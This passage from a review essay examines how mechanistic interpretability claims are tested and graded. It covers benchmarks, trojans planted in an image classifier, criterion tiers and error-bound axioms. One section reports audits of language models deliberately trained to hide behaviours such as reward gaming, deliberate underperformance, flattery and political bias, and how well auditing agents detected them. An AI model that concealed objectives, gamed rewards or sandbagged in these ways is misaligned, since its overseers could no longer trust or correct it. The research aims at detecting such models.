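| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, and the other 385 stopped one or two | No transistor is specialised for a game; they form simple parts such as adders |
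| Relating each transistor's switching to the picture | A few respond strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | The five examples shown have no direct connection with brightness |
| Correlating transistors | Most pairs are almost independent, but large groups are coordinated | Very simple interactions produce this pattern |
| Averaging activity over regions | Each region has its own rhythms | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
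| Testing whether one region's past predicts another's future | The registers influence the accumulator, but in Pitfall the accumulator does not influence the registers | The first is right and the second is wrong |
| Reducing all activity to six components | Some components follow the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

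An engineer would describe the chip as a machine that repeatedly reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and has an arithmetic unit carry it out on numbers held in registers. The seven analyses don't lead to this account, either separately or together. Most of the measurements are accurate, but each analysis examines something different, such as which transistors the games need or which regions oscillate, so the results can't confirm or correct one another. They also all come from the same three start-up sequences, which use many of the chip's functions at once.

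Jonas and Kording do not conclude that the methods are useless. They think that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, and that someone who understood binary numbers might have found an adder by looking for one. Wang and colleagues took a similar approach to the indirect-object task, studying one narrow behaviour with a guess about each step. The microprocessor study is therefore stronger evidence against collecting measurements without a shared hypothesis than against using several instruments to test one hypothesis.

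### Networks built around a known circuit

A chip differs from a neural network in many ways, so interpretability researchers have built networks with known circuits. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns a short program into transformer weights. Its users know what every component does, but the compiled weights look little like trained ones.

To make the networks more realistic, *InterpBench* (2024) trains transformers to implement the circuits of compiled ones. The training rewards a network when swapping a component's activation has the same effect as swapping the matching variable in the program, and penalizes it when components outside the circuit affect the output. The collection contains 85 networks based on Tracr circuits and one network, with 6 layers of 4 heads each, based on a simplified version of Wang and colleagues' circuit.

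Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, trained a similar network for the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares instruments on the same tasks and models. The benchmark also covers GPT-2 Small and three larger language models, whose circuits nobody knows. For those four it has to score a circuit by its faithfulness, which it defines as

*f*(*C*) = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)),

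where *m* is the logit difference, *C* the circuit, *N* the full model and ∅ the model with everything ablated. Each instrument has to supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards. One score, the performance ratio, is the average of *f* over these sizes, and higher is better. The other is the average distance between *f* and 1, and lower is better, because a circuit with *f* = 1 matches the full model.

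Mueller and colleagues could check the edges directly in the network with a known circuit. They used AUROC, the chance that an instrument ranks an edge from the circuit above one from outside it. The table shows this score beside the distance score for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small.

| Instrument | Known circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small, distance from full model (lower is better) |
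|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of every edge | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP with resample ablation | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, steps between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, steps between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Learning which edges to keep | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Similarity between activations, without intervention | 0.71 | 0.42 |

The instruments rank very differently in the two columns. Exact patching, which the EAP methods approximate, gave the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 Small but the worst ranking of the known circuit's edges. The similarity method, which uses no interventions, found the known circuit as well as one version of EAP-IG did, although its circuits in GPT-2 Small were far less faithful.

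EAP's results show how a score can favour an instrument that uses a similar method. In GPT-2 Small, EAP scores ten times better with resample ablation than with mean ablation, on a faithfulness test that also uses resampling. Mueller and colleagues expected this advantage because of the shared method. The advantage disappears when EAP is scored against the known circuit.

They suggest that exact patching did badly because it was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because it measures each edge alone when edges may matter in combination. Too few examples would normally pull a score towards 0.5, not far below it, so the second explanation is more plausible, if either is right. The known-circuit column comes from one small network, where random ranking scored 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. The columns also describe different networks,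 so an instrument could have found the right edges in one and the wrong edges in the other. Even so, the results give little reason to treat a faithful circuit as a correct one.

The benchmark's second part uses interchange interventions to test whether an instrument can find where a model stores a particular variable. In one task, the instrument has to find where Gemma 2 stores a city's continent, so that intervening there doesn't disturb the city's country or language. Averaged over layers, distributed alignment search got the predicted output in 75% of cases, selecting single neurons in 66%, selecting sparse-autoencoder features in 64%, and swapping the entire activation in 48%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than neurons on most of the other tasks either. Alignment search has an advantage because it is the only one of these methods that learns its directions from the hypothesis under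 test.

The same methods mostly failed to find a variable for the carried digit in two-digit addition. In Gemma 2, they did no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues say that the models may have no such variable, or may store it in a format that these methods miss. When the true mechanism isn't known, a low score could mean either that the method is poor or that the hypothesis is false.

On the indirect-object task, Mueller and colleagues got further than Wang and colleagues, who had swapped the S-Inhibition heads' entire outputs. When Mueller and colleagues assigned the position and name signals to whole heads, the best division put the position signal in heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 and the name signal in head 8.10. Assigning the signals to directions inside the heads predicted the effect of the swaps better, reducing the squared error from 2.45 to 2.20 for position and from 2.82 to 2.08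 for the name.

### Averaging several instruments

The closest thing to a direct test of combining instruments came in November 2025, when *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reported on a competition that used the benchmark. One team averaged the edge scores of EAP and both versions of EAP-IG. It also built a larger ensemble by adding a slower method that starts from the EAP-IG scores and learns which edges to keep.

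The larger ensemble had or tied for the highest performance ratio in all three settings the team entered. On the indirect-object task, it reached 2.43 in GPT-2 Small, compared with 2.30 for exact patching and 1.85 for the better EAP-IG version. In Qwen 2.5 it reached 1.88, compared with 1.63 for the best single instrument. But a ratio of 2.43 is an overshoot, like the 150% that Miller and colleagues measured, so it doesn't indicate a more accurate account. Averaging made almost no difference to the distance score, which measures resemblance to the full model. The best ensemble was 0.01 closer to the full model than the best EAP-type method in two settings and 0.01 further away in the third.

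All the methods in the ensemble are causal, so averaging them can cancel noise but not an error they share. The competition also has no ensemble results on the network with a known circuit, the only place where it could have tested whether the ensembles pick out the right edges.

Another team resampled the training sentences and discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign. Its circuits were among the closest to the full model on most tasks, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 their distance from the full model was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP. Arad and colleagues found no method that was best on both scores.

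A proper test must also specify the baseline for the combined verdict. The ten instruments that Mueller and colleagues tried on the known circuit averaged an AUROC of about 0.65, and the best reached 0.81. A combined ranking that scored 0.75 would do worse than the best instrument but better than one picked at random would do on average. Researchers studying a new network don't know in advance which instrument is best, and many would have trusted exact patching, which did worst on this circuit. Combining instruments could therefore be worthwhile as protection against a bad choice, even if it never beats the best instrument. To account for this, evaluators should choose the "best single instrument" on one set of networks and test it on another.

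### Implanted trojans

Other studies plant a behaviour and test whether people can find it. A trojan is a deliberately trained association between a trigger in a network's input and a wrong output. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) implanted 12 trojans in ResNet-50, an image classifier. Four of the triggers were stickers, four were visual styles such as jaguar fur, and four were everyday objects. For example, a smiley-face sticker made the network classify any picture as a bullfrog, and a fork anywhere in the scene made it classify the picture as a cicada.

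The tools generate images that push the network towards the wrong output, in the hope that people will recognise the trigger in them. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing tools and two of their own. For each tool, 100 people looked at its ten best images for a trojan and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. A tenth group of 100 saw the images from all nine tools.

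No single tool let people find the trigger more than half of the time, and none worked in general for the visual styles. The group with all the tools did best, but its lead was not statistically significant. That group also saw about 90 images per trojan instead of ten, so even a clear lead could have come from the extra images. A fairer control would have shown another group 90 images from the best tool. Casper and colleagues favour a toolbox over a search for one best method, because different tools succeeded on different trojans in ways that were hard to predict. That is a good reason to expect combining tools to help, but the experiment is weak evidence that it does.

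We also can't tell from the study whether looking inside the network adds anything to testing its behaviour, since no group worked from behavioural tests alone. In one relevant comparison, images made to excite neurons inside the network helped less than images made to excite the output neuron for the wrong class. Casper and colleagues suspect that recognising a trigger involves patterns across many neurons, and that pictures of single neurons mostly distract.

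The researchers also tested 16 saliency-map methods on images that contained the trigger. Most still had trouble marking its location better than a simple edge detector did.

### Audits of models with hidden behaviours

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, gaming its training reward, and to conceal it, then asked four teams to audit the model. Three of the teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The behavioural techniques from that audit included having the model write the user's next message and having it continue plain text outside the chat format. In another 2025 audit, by Taylor and colleagues, the models' outputs alone were not enough to identify which models underperformed on purpose. With so few teams and models, it is hard to tell whether a tool or a team's skill made the difference,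 and people who have learned the answer can't take the same test again.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, and built 56 models for it to investigate. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a bias towards Russia's interests and praise reserved for Anthropic researchers. For each behaviour they made four models, two trained on example conversations and two on invented documents describing the behaviour. Within each pair, they trained one model on evasive answers and the other with a method that also penalises confessions.

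The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any of them was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were behavioural, and each used a second language model to write up to 100 varied prompts at a time, then returned all the answers together. Continuing plain text this way raised success to 58.0%, writing the user's next message raised it to 53.2%, and forcing the opening words of the model's reply raised it to 51.6%. Without the second language model, the same three techniques did no better than chat.

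Interpretability tools helped on the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and been trained only on evasive answers. The five tools raised success on these models from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models whose training had penalised confessions. In the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and been penalised for confessing, no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

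One case shows how an internal measurement can direct a behavioural test. A model that had learned from documents was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when someone raised specific legislation. An agent that could only chat with the model identified this bias in 1 of 16 runs. When the agent also had a list of active sparse-autoencoder features, some of which concerned governance and regulation, it asked about policy and identified the bias in 8 runs. The behavioural tools still did better, and with two of them the agent identified the bias in 15 of 16 runs.

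The comparison between behavioural and interpretability tools isn't quite even. The agent could give the best behavioural tools a hint about what to look for, whereas the sparse autoencoder and two other interpretability tools returned a fixed report on 50 general prompts, where a behaviour that needs a special context may leave no trace. The results support the claim that the behavioural tools beat the interpretability tools in their tested forms, which is what an auditor choosing between them today needs to know. They are weaker evidence about what someone could learn from the model's internals if they could direct the measurement.

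Sheshadri and colleagues never gave the agent all the tools at once, so they didn't test combination either. But they found that adding a tool can make the agent less successful. Its success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9% when it could read summaries of conversations that Petri, another automated auditor, had already held with the model. The summaries helped the agent detect models that give in to users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but it found the animal-welfare behaviour less often (37 of 64, down from 60). With the summaries, the agent questioned the model about a third as often, and in half of these runs it used its questions to follow up leads from the summaries.

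Steering the model towards honesty by adding a direction to its activations reduced success more, to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued these false leads. Calculations about independent evidence assume that an investigator makes full use of every result. An investigator with limited time may do better to run each instrument separately and then compare the findings. Doing this with chat and Petri might have given the better of the two results on each behaviour, although with twice as many guesses.

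### Planted and learned mechanisms

All these tests involve a trade-off. If researchers let a network learn freely, they can't be sure which algorithm it learned, but if they force an algorithm on it, the result may not resemble what learning produces. Small networks that learn modular addition are a partial exception, because researchers have worked out the learned algorithm in detail. Training in the style of *InterpBench* suppresses the influence of components outside the circuit. Researchers can then rely on that circuit as the correct answer, but the training also removes backup heads like those that made ablation misleading in GPT-2 Small. An instrument could therefore do well on such a network and still fail on one that has backup heads.

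Planted behaviours have similar weaknesses. Casper and colleagues point out that networks tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations, so real faults may be harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training changes a small and easily read part of a model. Planting can also leave accidental traces. An error in the training data made some models in Sheshadri and colleagues' first batch add an invented user's reply to their own answers, and the researchers had to correct the data and retrain those models. The training format probably also helps plain-text continuation succeed on models trained on documents, since the tool prompts the model to produce text like the documents that described the behaviour.

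The audits also differ from the benchmark in that they test only whether an agent can identify a model's behaviour. An agent that guesses "flatters the user" gets full credit, whether it learned this from an activation or from a few minutes of conversation. It could be right in all 16 runs without identifying any attention heads. Success at auditing is evidence that a set of tools helps detect behaviours, but explaining how the model produces the flattery would require the kind of evidence that Wang and colleagues collected for "Mary" and "John".

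## Grading the combined evidence

Nobody knows for certain how GPT-2 Small arrives at "Mary", so any overall judgement of the indirect-object circuit must be based on the evidence alone. A grading scheme specifies in advance how much evidence a claim needs for each grade. Medical researchers have long used such schemes, and the most detailed one for neural networks is partly based on them.

### Precedents in medicine

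In 1965, the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill listed nine considerations that support a causal reading of an association: strength, consistency, specificity, timing, a dose–response gradient, plausibility, coherence, experiment and analogy. He did not intend them as a checklist. GRADE, a scheme from 2004, sorts evidence in clinical medicine into four grades, from High to Very Low. Reviewers lower the grade for specified reasons, for instance because studies disagree, estimates are imprecise or negative results probably went unpublished.

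Both schemes concern whether something has an effect, which researchers can often establish without knowing how it works. Hill considered a plausible biological mechanism helpful but not essential, because what seems plausible depends on what biologists know at the time. Claims in mechanistic interpretability, however, are about how something works. Showing that removing some attention heads reliably harms performance on a task is roughly like showing in a good drug trial that a drug has an effect, and it leaves most of a mechanistic claim untested.

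### Five tiers and two other verdicts

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* cites both Hill and GRADE as precedents. The site grades claims of the form "component C implements computation T in model M" on 27 criteria, which it groups under five kinds of validity:

- Construct: is the claimed mechanism a well-defined thing that tests could refute?
- Internal: do interventions show that it produces the behaviour?
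- External: do interventions have the expected wider effects, and does the result hold under other conditions?
- Measurement: are the instruments reliable and calibrated?
- Interpretive: does the evidence justify the description?

The criteria determine which of five tiers a claim reaches. Each tier also requires everything in the tiers before it.

| Tier | Additional evidence required | An example from the site |
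|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposed | A defined mechanism, a prediction that could fail, and one measurement | Probing results without an intervention |
| 2. Causally suggestive | Removing the mechanism does more harm than removing equally many random components; the effect is large in absolute terms; the claim states its level of description | Most published circuits |
| 3. Mechanistically supported | The mechanism alone reproduces the behaviour; removing it mostly spares other behaviours; the result holds across at least two of templates, ablation methods and random seeds; the main measurement is reliable, and a published value exists for comparison | The Greater-Than circuit |
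| 4. Triangulated | Two methods with different assumptions confirm the mechanism; it appears on two new sets of prompts or in two model sizes; different search procedures find overlapping circuits; of three independent predictions, different methods have confirmed at least two | Induction heads |
| 5. Validated (within scope) | All five kinds of validity pass; researchers know what every component does; a new quantitative prediction has come true; tests show where the mechanism stops working | Modular addition in a small transformer |

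A claim that meets all but one of a tier's requirements stays in the tier below. New evidence can also lower a claim's tier.

Two verdicts lie outside this order. A claim is "Underdetermined" when the evidence is about equally probable under rival mechanisms. The site's example is a circuit that completes code comments by naming the next variable. The model might track which name belongs to which argument, or it might copy from a fixed position, and the patching results fit both. A claim is "Disconfirmed" when one of its predictions fails, when the result is an artefact of the instrument, or when researchers cannot separate the supposed mechanism from something else. For example, a "bias circuit" may be the same as the circuit for knowledge about gender.

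### The weakest-link rule

The site does not average the five kinds of validity. Each one sets a ceiling, and the claim gets the lowest:

tier = min(construct, internal, external, measurement, interpretive).

Suppose the evidence for a claim allows tier 5 on internal and interpretive validity and tier 4 on construct and external validity. On measurement it allows only tier 1, because the researchers used twelve sentences and another twelve gave a different result. The average is (5 + 5 + 4 + 4 + 1) / 5 = 3.8, which rounds to tier 4, "Triangulated". The weakest-link rule gives tier 1, "Proposed", and is clearly better here because the other four ratings depend on the same unreliable numbers.

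Now suppose the researchers measured well but studied a single template, so measurement gets the 4 and external validity gets the 1. The average is still 3.8 and the tier is still "Proposed", but the researchers could now remove much of the weakness without a new experiment by narrowing their claim. Neither rule distinguishes these cases, even though a low rating for measurement undermines the other ratings and a low rating for external validity mainly limits the claim's scope.

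The formula also leaves part of the rule unspecified. *Verdicts* limits a claim to "Proposed" when measurement is unreliable, but gives no ceilings for the other four kinds of validity, so the grader has to decide what a "partial" or "weak" rating on those allows. To preserve some of the detail, the site requires every verdict to name its strongest and weakest evidence, the main gap and the scope. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Anatomy* also requires a partial verdict to list the kinds of validity that nobody has addressed, so that readers don't assume the claim has met them.

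### The indirect-object circuit, criterion by criterion

The site's *Case Study* on the indirect-object circuit rates Wang and colleagues' claim on all 27 criteria.

| Kind of validity | Pass or strong | Partial | Weak, untested or unreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | Falsifiability; weights that fit the roles | Minimality; agreement between methods | Specificity to the task |
| Internal | Necessity; sufficiency | Consistency | Specificity; control of confounds |
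| External | Size of the effect | Graded response; robustness | Steering; selectivity; other architectures |
| Measurement | Separation from a random baseline | Stability across conditions; coverage of the behaviour | Reliability; sensitivity; calibration |
| Interpretive | Stated level; evidence that fits the level; coherent account | Honesty about scope | Exclusion of alternatives |

The first column has nine criteria, the second has eight and the third has ten. With half a point for each partial result, the circuit would score 13 out of 27, or 48%. Readers can't tell from this number what to do next, but they can from the tier rules. The circuit meets the three extra requirements for tier 2 (necessity, effect size and a stated level). It does not qualify for tier 3 because nobody has shown that removing it spares other tasks, and because Wang and colleagues reported no confidence interval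 or reference value for their main score. The verdict is therefore "Causally suggestive", which the *Case Study* qualifies as "approaching Mechanistically supported".

The grade is reasonable, but some of the reasons given for it are wrong. The *Case Study* correctly uses the 87% faithfulness score as evidence for sufficiency. It also uses the score as evidence for effect size, and in two places treats it as a measure of the damage done by removing the circuit, which it is not.

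The evidence for necessity has a similar problem. According to the *Case Study*, removing head 9.9 alone lowers the logit difference by about 1.2, a third of the full 3.56. But when Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, or about 0.18. The 1.2 may come from a different experiment, patching the head's direct route to the output. Shi and colleagues provide better evidence that the whole circuit is necessary. They found that knocking it out did more damage than knocking out a random subnetwork of the same size.

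The *Case Study* is too harsh elsewhere. It states that nobody has evaluated GPT-2 Medium, but Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at it. It also states that all the analysis uses mean ablation, but path patching inserts values from another sentence. The *Case Study* also contradicts itself. It passes the circuit on interpretation because the evidence fits an algorithmic claim, but in a later table on the same page it leaves the algorithmic column empty and describes that column as having no valid evidence.

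The site also states that faithfulness falls below 50% under resample ablation. The direction of that change is right, since Miller and colleagues describe the circuit as much less faithful than reported. But the score rose to about 150% when they ablated individual connections, so changing the method can raise or lower it.

### One circuit, four verdicts

Other pages of the site give the same circuit, or parts of it, different grades.

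- Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 2* agrees with "Causally suggestive" for the 26 heads.
- The site's protocol for comparing instruments places the circuit at "Underdetermined", because a weight classifier and edge attribution patching picked almost entirely different components.
- Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 3* presents the three Name Movers as "Mechanistically supported".
- Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 4* lists the circuit's "robust core" as "Triangulated". The core consists of the heads on which three searches agree: Wang and colleagues' manual analysis, EAP-IG, and ACDC, an automatic method that tests connections by patching them one at a time.

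Different claims can deserve different grades. The evidence doesn't justify a higher grade for either the three heads or the core, although a claim about three heads might well have better support than one about 26, and a claim about a core might have better support than one about the whole.

The verdict on the Name Movers relies on 87% recovery to prove that three heads are sufficient, but that figure is for all 26. Its figure for the drop in logit difference when the three are removed, more than 0.7, conflicts with the 5% loss that Wang and colleagues measured. Its specificity score of 14.2 against subject–verb agreement has no source, and the *Case Study* lists specificity as untested.

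The verdict on the core is logically flawed because the core is defined as the heads that every search returned, so agreement on it is guaranteed unless the set is empty. To test agreement, researchers would have to measure the overlap between the full circuits and compare it with the overlap expected by chance. All three searches also rely mainly on patching, and according to the same page, variants of patching are closer to replication than to triangulation. Wang and colleagues also examined weights, but to interpret heads that patching had already found.

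Mechanistic Validity is also inconsistent about what each tier requires. The quick-reference table in *How to Write a Verdict Statement* has looser rules than *Verdicts*, and *Verdict Anatomy* has a third set of rules.

| Page | Required for "Mechanistically supported" | Required for "Triangulated" |
|---|---|---|
| *Verdicts* | Sufficiency, specificity, consistency, reliability and calibration | Agreement between methods with different assumptions, and three further conditions |
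| *Verdict Anatomy* | Necessity and sufficiency, with specificity and consistency partly addressed | All five internal criteria, one external and one construct criterion |
| *How to Write a Verdict Statement* | Necessity and sufficiency | All five internal criteria, one external and one construct criterion |

Under the rules in the last row, Wang and colleagues' circuit would reach tier 3 on its original evidence. Under the last two rows, a claim can also be "Triangulated" without any agreement between independent methods, because the construct criterion could be falsifiability.

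Verdicts on other claims also vary. *Verdicts* places the Greater-Than circuit in tier 3, but Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* places it in tier 2. The same index labels the code-comment circuit "Causally suggestive", although that circuit is the example of an underdetermined claim. *Verdict Anatomy* uses an MLP layer as an example of "Mechanistically supported", but *How to Write a Verdict Statement* rates the same layer only "Causally suggestive (pending baselines)", with every internal criterion still open. Some of these verdicts may be illustrations rather than serious assessments, but none are labeled that way. The disagreement therefore comes more from loose rules than from differences between the claims.

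### A verdict for each claim

Giving each claim about the circuit its own verdict removes much of the confusion. The table applies the stricter rules from *Verdicts* to the original experiments. All the claims concern GPT-2 Small and sentences like those from the 15 templates.

| Claim | Verdict | Main reason | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 copy the name they attend to | Causally suggestive | Attention, weights and the patching of direct routes all fit | Specificity to names and to this task |
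| The 26 heads can do most of the task together | Causally suggestive | They recover 87% under mean ablation | The score changes with the ablation method |
| The model detects the repeated name, suppresses it and copies the other | Causally suggestive | Inverting two signals reversed the model's preference | The early heads and the MLP layers |
| The model normally relies on these 26 heads and not on some other set | Underdetermined | Other sets do the task about as well | A test that separates the sets while the model runs normally |
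| The model works out who receives the drink | Proposed | It usually gives the right name | Repeating "Mary" causes errors that this claim doesn't predict |

The second and fourth rows show how "Causally suggestive" and "Underdetermined" can both be right about one circuit. The site's stated reason for "Underdetermined" is weak, because two instruments can disagree when one is poor, and that doesn't make two mechanisms equally probable. The better reason is that searches keep returning different circuits. Méloux and colleagues found many different circuits in GPT-2 Small by varying five search settings at once, and no version of EAP consistently gave less varied results.

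The grade in the first row depends on how one reads the necessity rule. If necessity requires that ablation cause substantial harm, the three best-understood heads in the circuit would stay at "Proposed", since other heads take over when these are ablated. *Verdicts* also accepts "disrupting" a mechanism, and patching the direct routes counts as disruption because the backup heads can't respond to it. But a strict reader could object that this wording lets the grader choose between experiments with opposite results.

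### Letter grades from probabilistic logic

A grade computed by software would depend less on the grader's judgement. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, call for a public platform where researchers could record replications, criticisms and negative results, and continually revise their judgement of published claims. In an appendix, they sketch how software could grade the claim that a circuit is minimal.

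The sketch uses Probabilistic Soft Logic, in which a statement's truth value can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A language model first extracts results from a paper, such as how much performance falls when researchers remove each edge. Weighted rules then connect these results to statements that nobody can observe directly, such as "this edge is critical" and "this circuit is minimal". The software finds the truth values that violate the rules least. Thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.60 convert the value for "minimal" into a letter grade from A to E.

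The weights matter a great deal. Suppose one rule requires a value of at least 0.95 because every edge seems critical, while another requires at most 0.55 because a smaller circuit works almost as well. If the penalty grows in proportion to the violation, the total is

*w*₁ · max(0, 0.95 − *m*) + *w*₂ · max(0, *m* − 0.55),

where *m* is the truth value of "minimal". The best *m* is 0.95 when *w*₁ is larger and 0.55 when *w*₂ is larger. A small change in the weights can therefore move the circuit from the highest threshold to below the lowest. Lan and colleagues propose learning the weights from data, but choosing weights that make correct grades likely would require a collection of claims whose correct grades are known. They report no results for this part of the proposal and treat any computed score as a suggestion for people to check.

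They did build a simpler tool, in which a language model checks an explanation against ten guidelines. A toy explanation of the indirect-object circuit passed eight and failed the two on repeating the analysis with different random seeds and exploring ties when pruning the circuit. The tool checks whether the text provides evidence, not whether the evidence is sound, so it would presumably accept the misused 87%. None of the guidelines covers whether the circuit is specific to the task, the most prominent gap in the *Case Study*, while two of them concern whether the circuit is small.

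Their worked example of a human audit is closer to the weakest-link rule. An invented study claims to have found the components that a medical model uses to recognise heart attacks. The data, controls and reproduction are sound, but the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors compare the logits for "urgent" and "not urgent", several of the components have no effect or the opposite effect, so they reject the central claim, however good the rest of the study is.

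### Error bounds and modular addition

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, replace grades with measured error rates. They treat an explanation as a program whose steps correspond to the steps of the network. One function, α, translates activations into the program's symbols, much as a probe does. Another, γ, translates symbols back into activations. The explanation then has to satisfy four axioms:

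1. At every step, the program run from the start has the same symbols that α reads from the network.
2. Each single program step, given the symbols read from the network just before it, produces the next symbols correctly.
3. Replacing all the network's steps up to some point with the program's leaves the final output unchanged.
4. Replacing any single step with the program's leaves the final output unchanged.

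Each axiom has to hold on at least a share 1 − ε of inputs. The first, for example, is

Pr[α(network state at step *i*) = program state at step *i*] ≥ 1 − ε.

Axioms 1 and 3 are not redundant, because errors accumulate across steps. If each of ten steps is wrong on 2% of inputs, the whole program could be wrong on as many as 20%. The axioms also combine two kinds of evidence, since the first two rely on reading activations and the last two on interventions.

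Palumbo and colleagues tested the field's best-understood example, a transformer with one block that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues had worked out its algorithm. The network represents the inputs *a* and *b* as sines and cosines at five frequencies, and uses trigonometric identities to combine them into sines and cosines of their sum. It then scores each possible answer *c* by

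Σ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

summed over the frequencies *w*. The score is highest when *c* is the right remainder. Nanda and colleagues' evidence resembled axioms 2 and 4, but they had not tested whether errors accumulate.

The explanation satisfied the axioms with ε = 0.000335. This is an upper 95% confidence bound, the value that zero mismatches in roughly 8,900 test cases would give. But the network's intermediate values are continuous, so the test needs a rule for when two of them count as equal. For the second step, Palumbo and colleagues counted values as equal if they had identical effects on everything downstream. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, ε for axioms 1 and 2 rose to 1, meaning the program and the network disagreed on essentially every input.

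This doesn't refute the algorithm, because a state may consist of several numbers, and a difference in any of them would count as a mismatch. But it conflicts with the site's *Case Study* on modular addition, which describes the algorithm as accounting for all of the model's computation with "no unexplained variance" and awards it the highest tier. Some of that tier's other requirements were also easy to meet. The network learned only one task, so specificity passes trivially. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 5* counts failure on multiplication as a test of the mechanism's limits, but a network trained only to add would fail at multiplication whatever its mechanism.

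Palumbo and colleagues' second network shows why one number isn't enough. The network takes ten conditions on five true-or-false variables and determines whether all ten can be satisfied at once. Each condition is satisfied if at least one of its two statements holds. According to their explanation, the first block parses the conditions, and 34 neurons in the second block test possible assignments. Palumbo and colleagues described these neurons in two ways, with a simple list of the assignments that activate each one and with more complex decision trees.

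| Error rate ε | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which neurons are active | 0.309 | 0.182 |
| Preserving the network's output after replacement | 0.0029 | 0.0128 |

The simple lists are much worse at predicting what happens inside the network but better at preserving its output, so a researcher who tested only outputs would prefer the less accurate account of the neurons.

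Applying the axioms to the indirect-object task would require a program for the whole computation, with a translation for each intermediate state. Wang and colleagues' account lacks several of these translations, since it does not specify the format of the position and name signals or give the MLP layers a role.

### Tests across models and languages

Two other proposals give a yes-or-no decision instead of a grade. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (2026) proposes three stages called Predict, Intervene and Validate. Researchers first register a prediction and test it blind on models they have not seen. They then intervene at varying strengths, with controls. Finally, they test whether the claim holds under new conditions without adjusting any settings.

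Bugaud tried this on the claim that certain dimensions of simple recurrent networks' internal state do not vary with the input. On 300 new models, the blind predictions had an AUROC of 0.97. All 393 interventions on the proposed mechanism broke it, and all 160 tests on a problem 12.5 times larger succeeded. Thirteen of 15 candidate hypotheses failed the thresholds set in advance, which is more informative than those successes because a procedure that accepts everything provides no evidence. The method is for claims about populations of models, so it can't grade a claim about GPT-2 Small alone. Researchers could use it to test whether retrained copies of the model develop the same circuit.

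Long (2025), in *Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, uses "triangulation" to mean combining evidence from different languages, scripts and styles rather than instruments. A circuit must be necessary and sufficient for a behaviour in each language. Its activations must also be interchangeable between sentences that mean the same thing, while swapping components that only detect the language must have little effect. Each language's score is the share of interventions with the predicted result, and every language must reach the threshold.

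These tests rule out an important rival explanation, that the circuit responds to surface features of one language. But they are all interventions, so a flaw in patching could recur in every language. Long limits how far a patched activation may lie from the original, which should make some artefacts less likely but would not prevent other heads from compensating for an ablation. A claim could pass Long's test and still lack support from the weights or from activations in an unaltered run.

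Requiring the lowest score to pass also makes chance failures more likely. Suppose a circuit behaves as predicted 85% of the time in each of ten languages, and researchers run 50 interventions per language with a passing threshold of 80%. The probability that at least one language falls below the threshold by chance is about 72%. The weakest-link rule has the same problem whenever its ratings are noisy. Long recommends reporting each score's uncertainty, but describes a protocol, not a completed experiment.

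*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses this kind of uncertainty with confidence intervals that stay valid however often researchers look at the results and decide whether to continue. On indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 Small, the approach certified some claims of high fidelity and showed that some apparent differences between methods had no statistical support. Such intervals could fill the reliability gap in the *Case Study*, but not the gap in specificity.

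### Are the thresholds arbitrary?

Every scheme so far needs cut-offs, many of which have no stated basis. *Verdict Tier 2* requires a specificity score above 10 or "meaningful task separation" for promotion, but doesn't justify the number or define "meaningful". The site's protocol for comparing instruments accepts a Jaccard similarity of 0.5 as convergence, although the same page describes values from 0.4 to 0.7 as only moderate.

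Long's proposal contains the best reply to this objection. Researchers can run the whole procedure on placebo circuits, which are either random or optimised to detect irrelevant cues, and set the threshold so that few of them pass. The threshold then corresponds to a known rate of false acceptances. Researchers could also test correct claims about networks with known circuits to measure how often the procedure rejects them.

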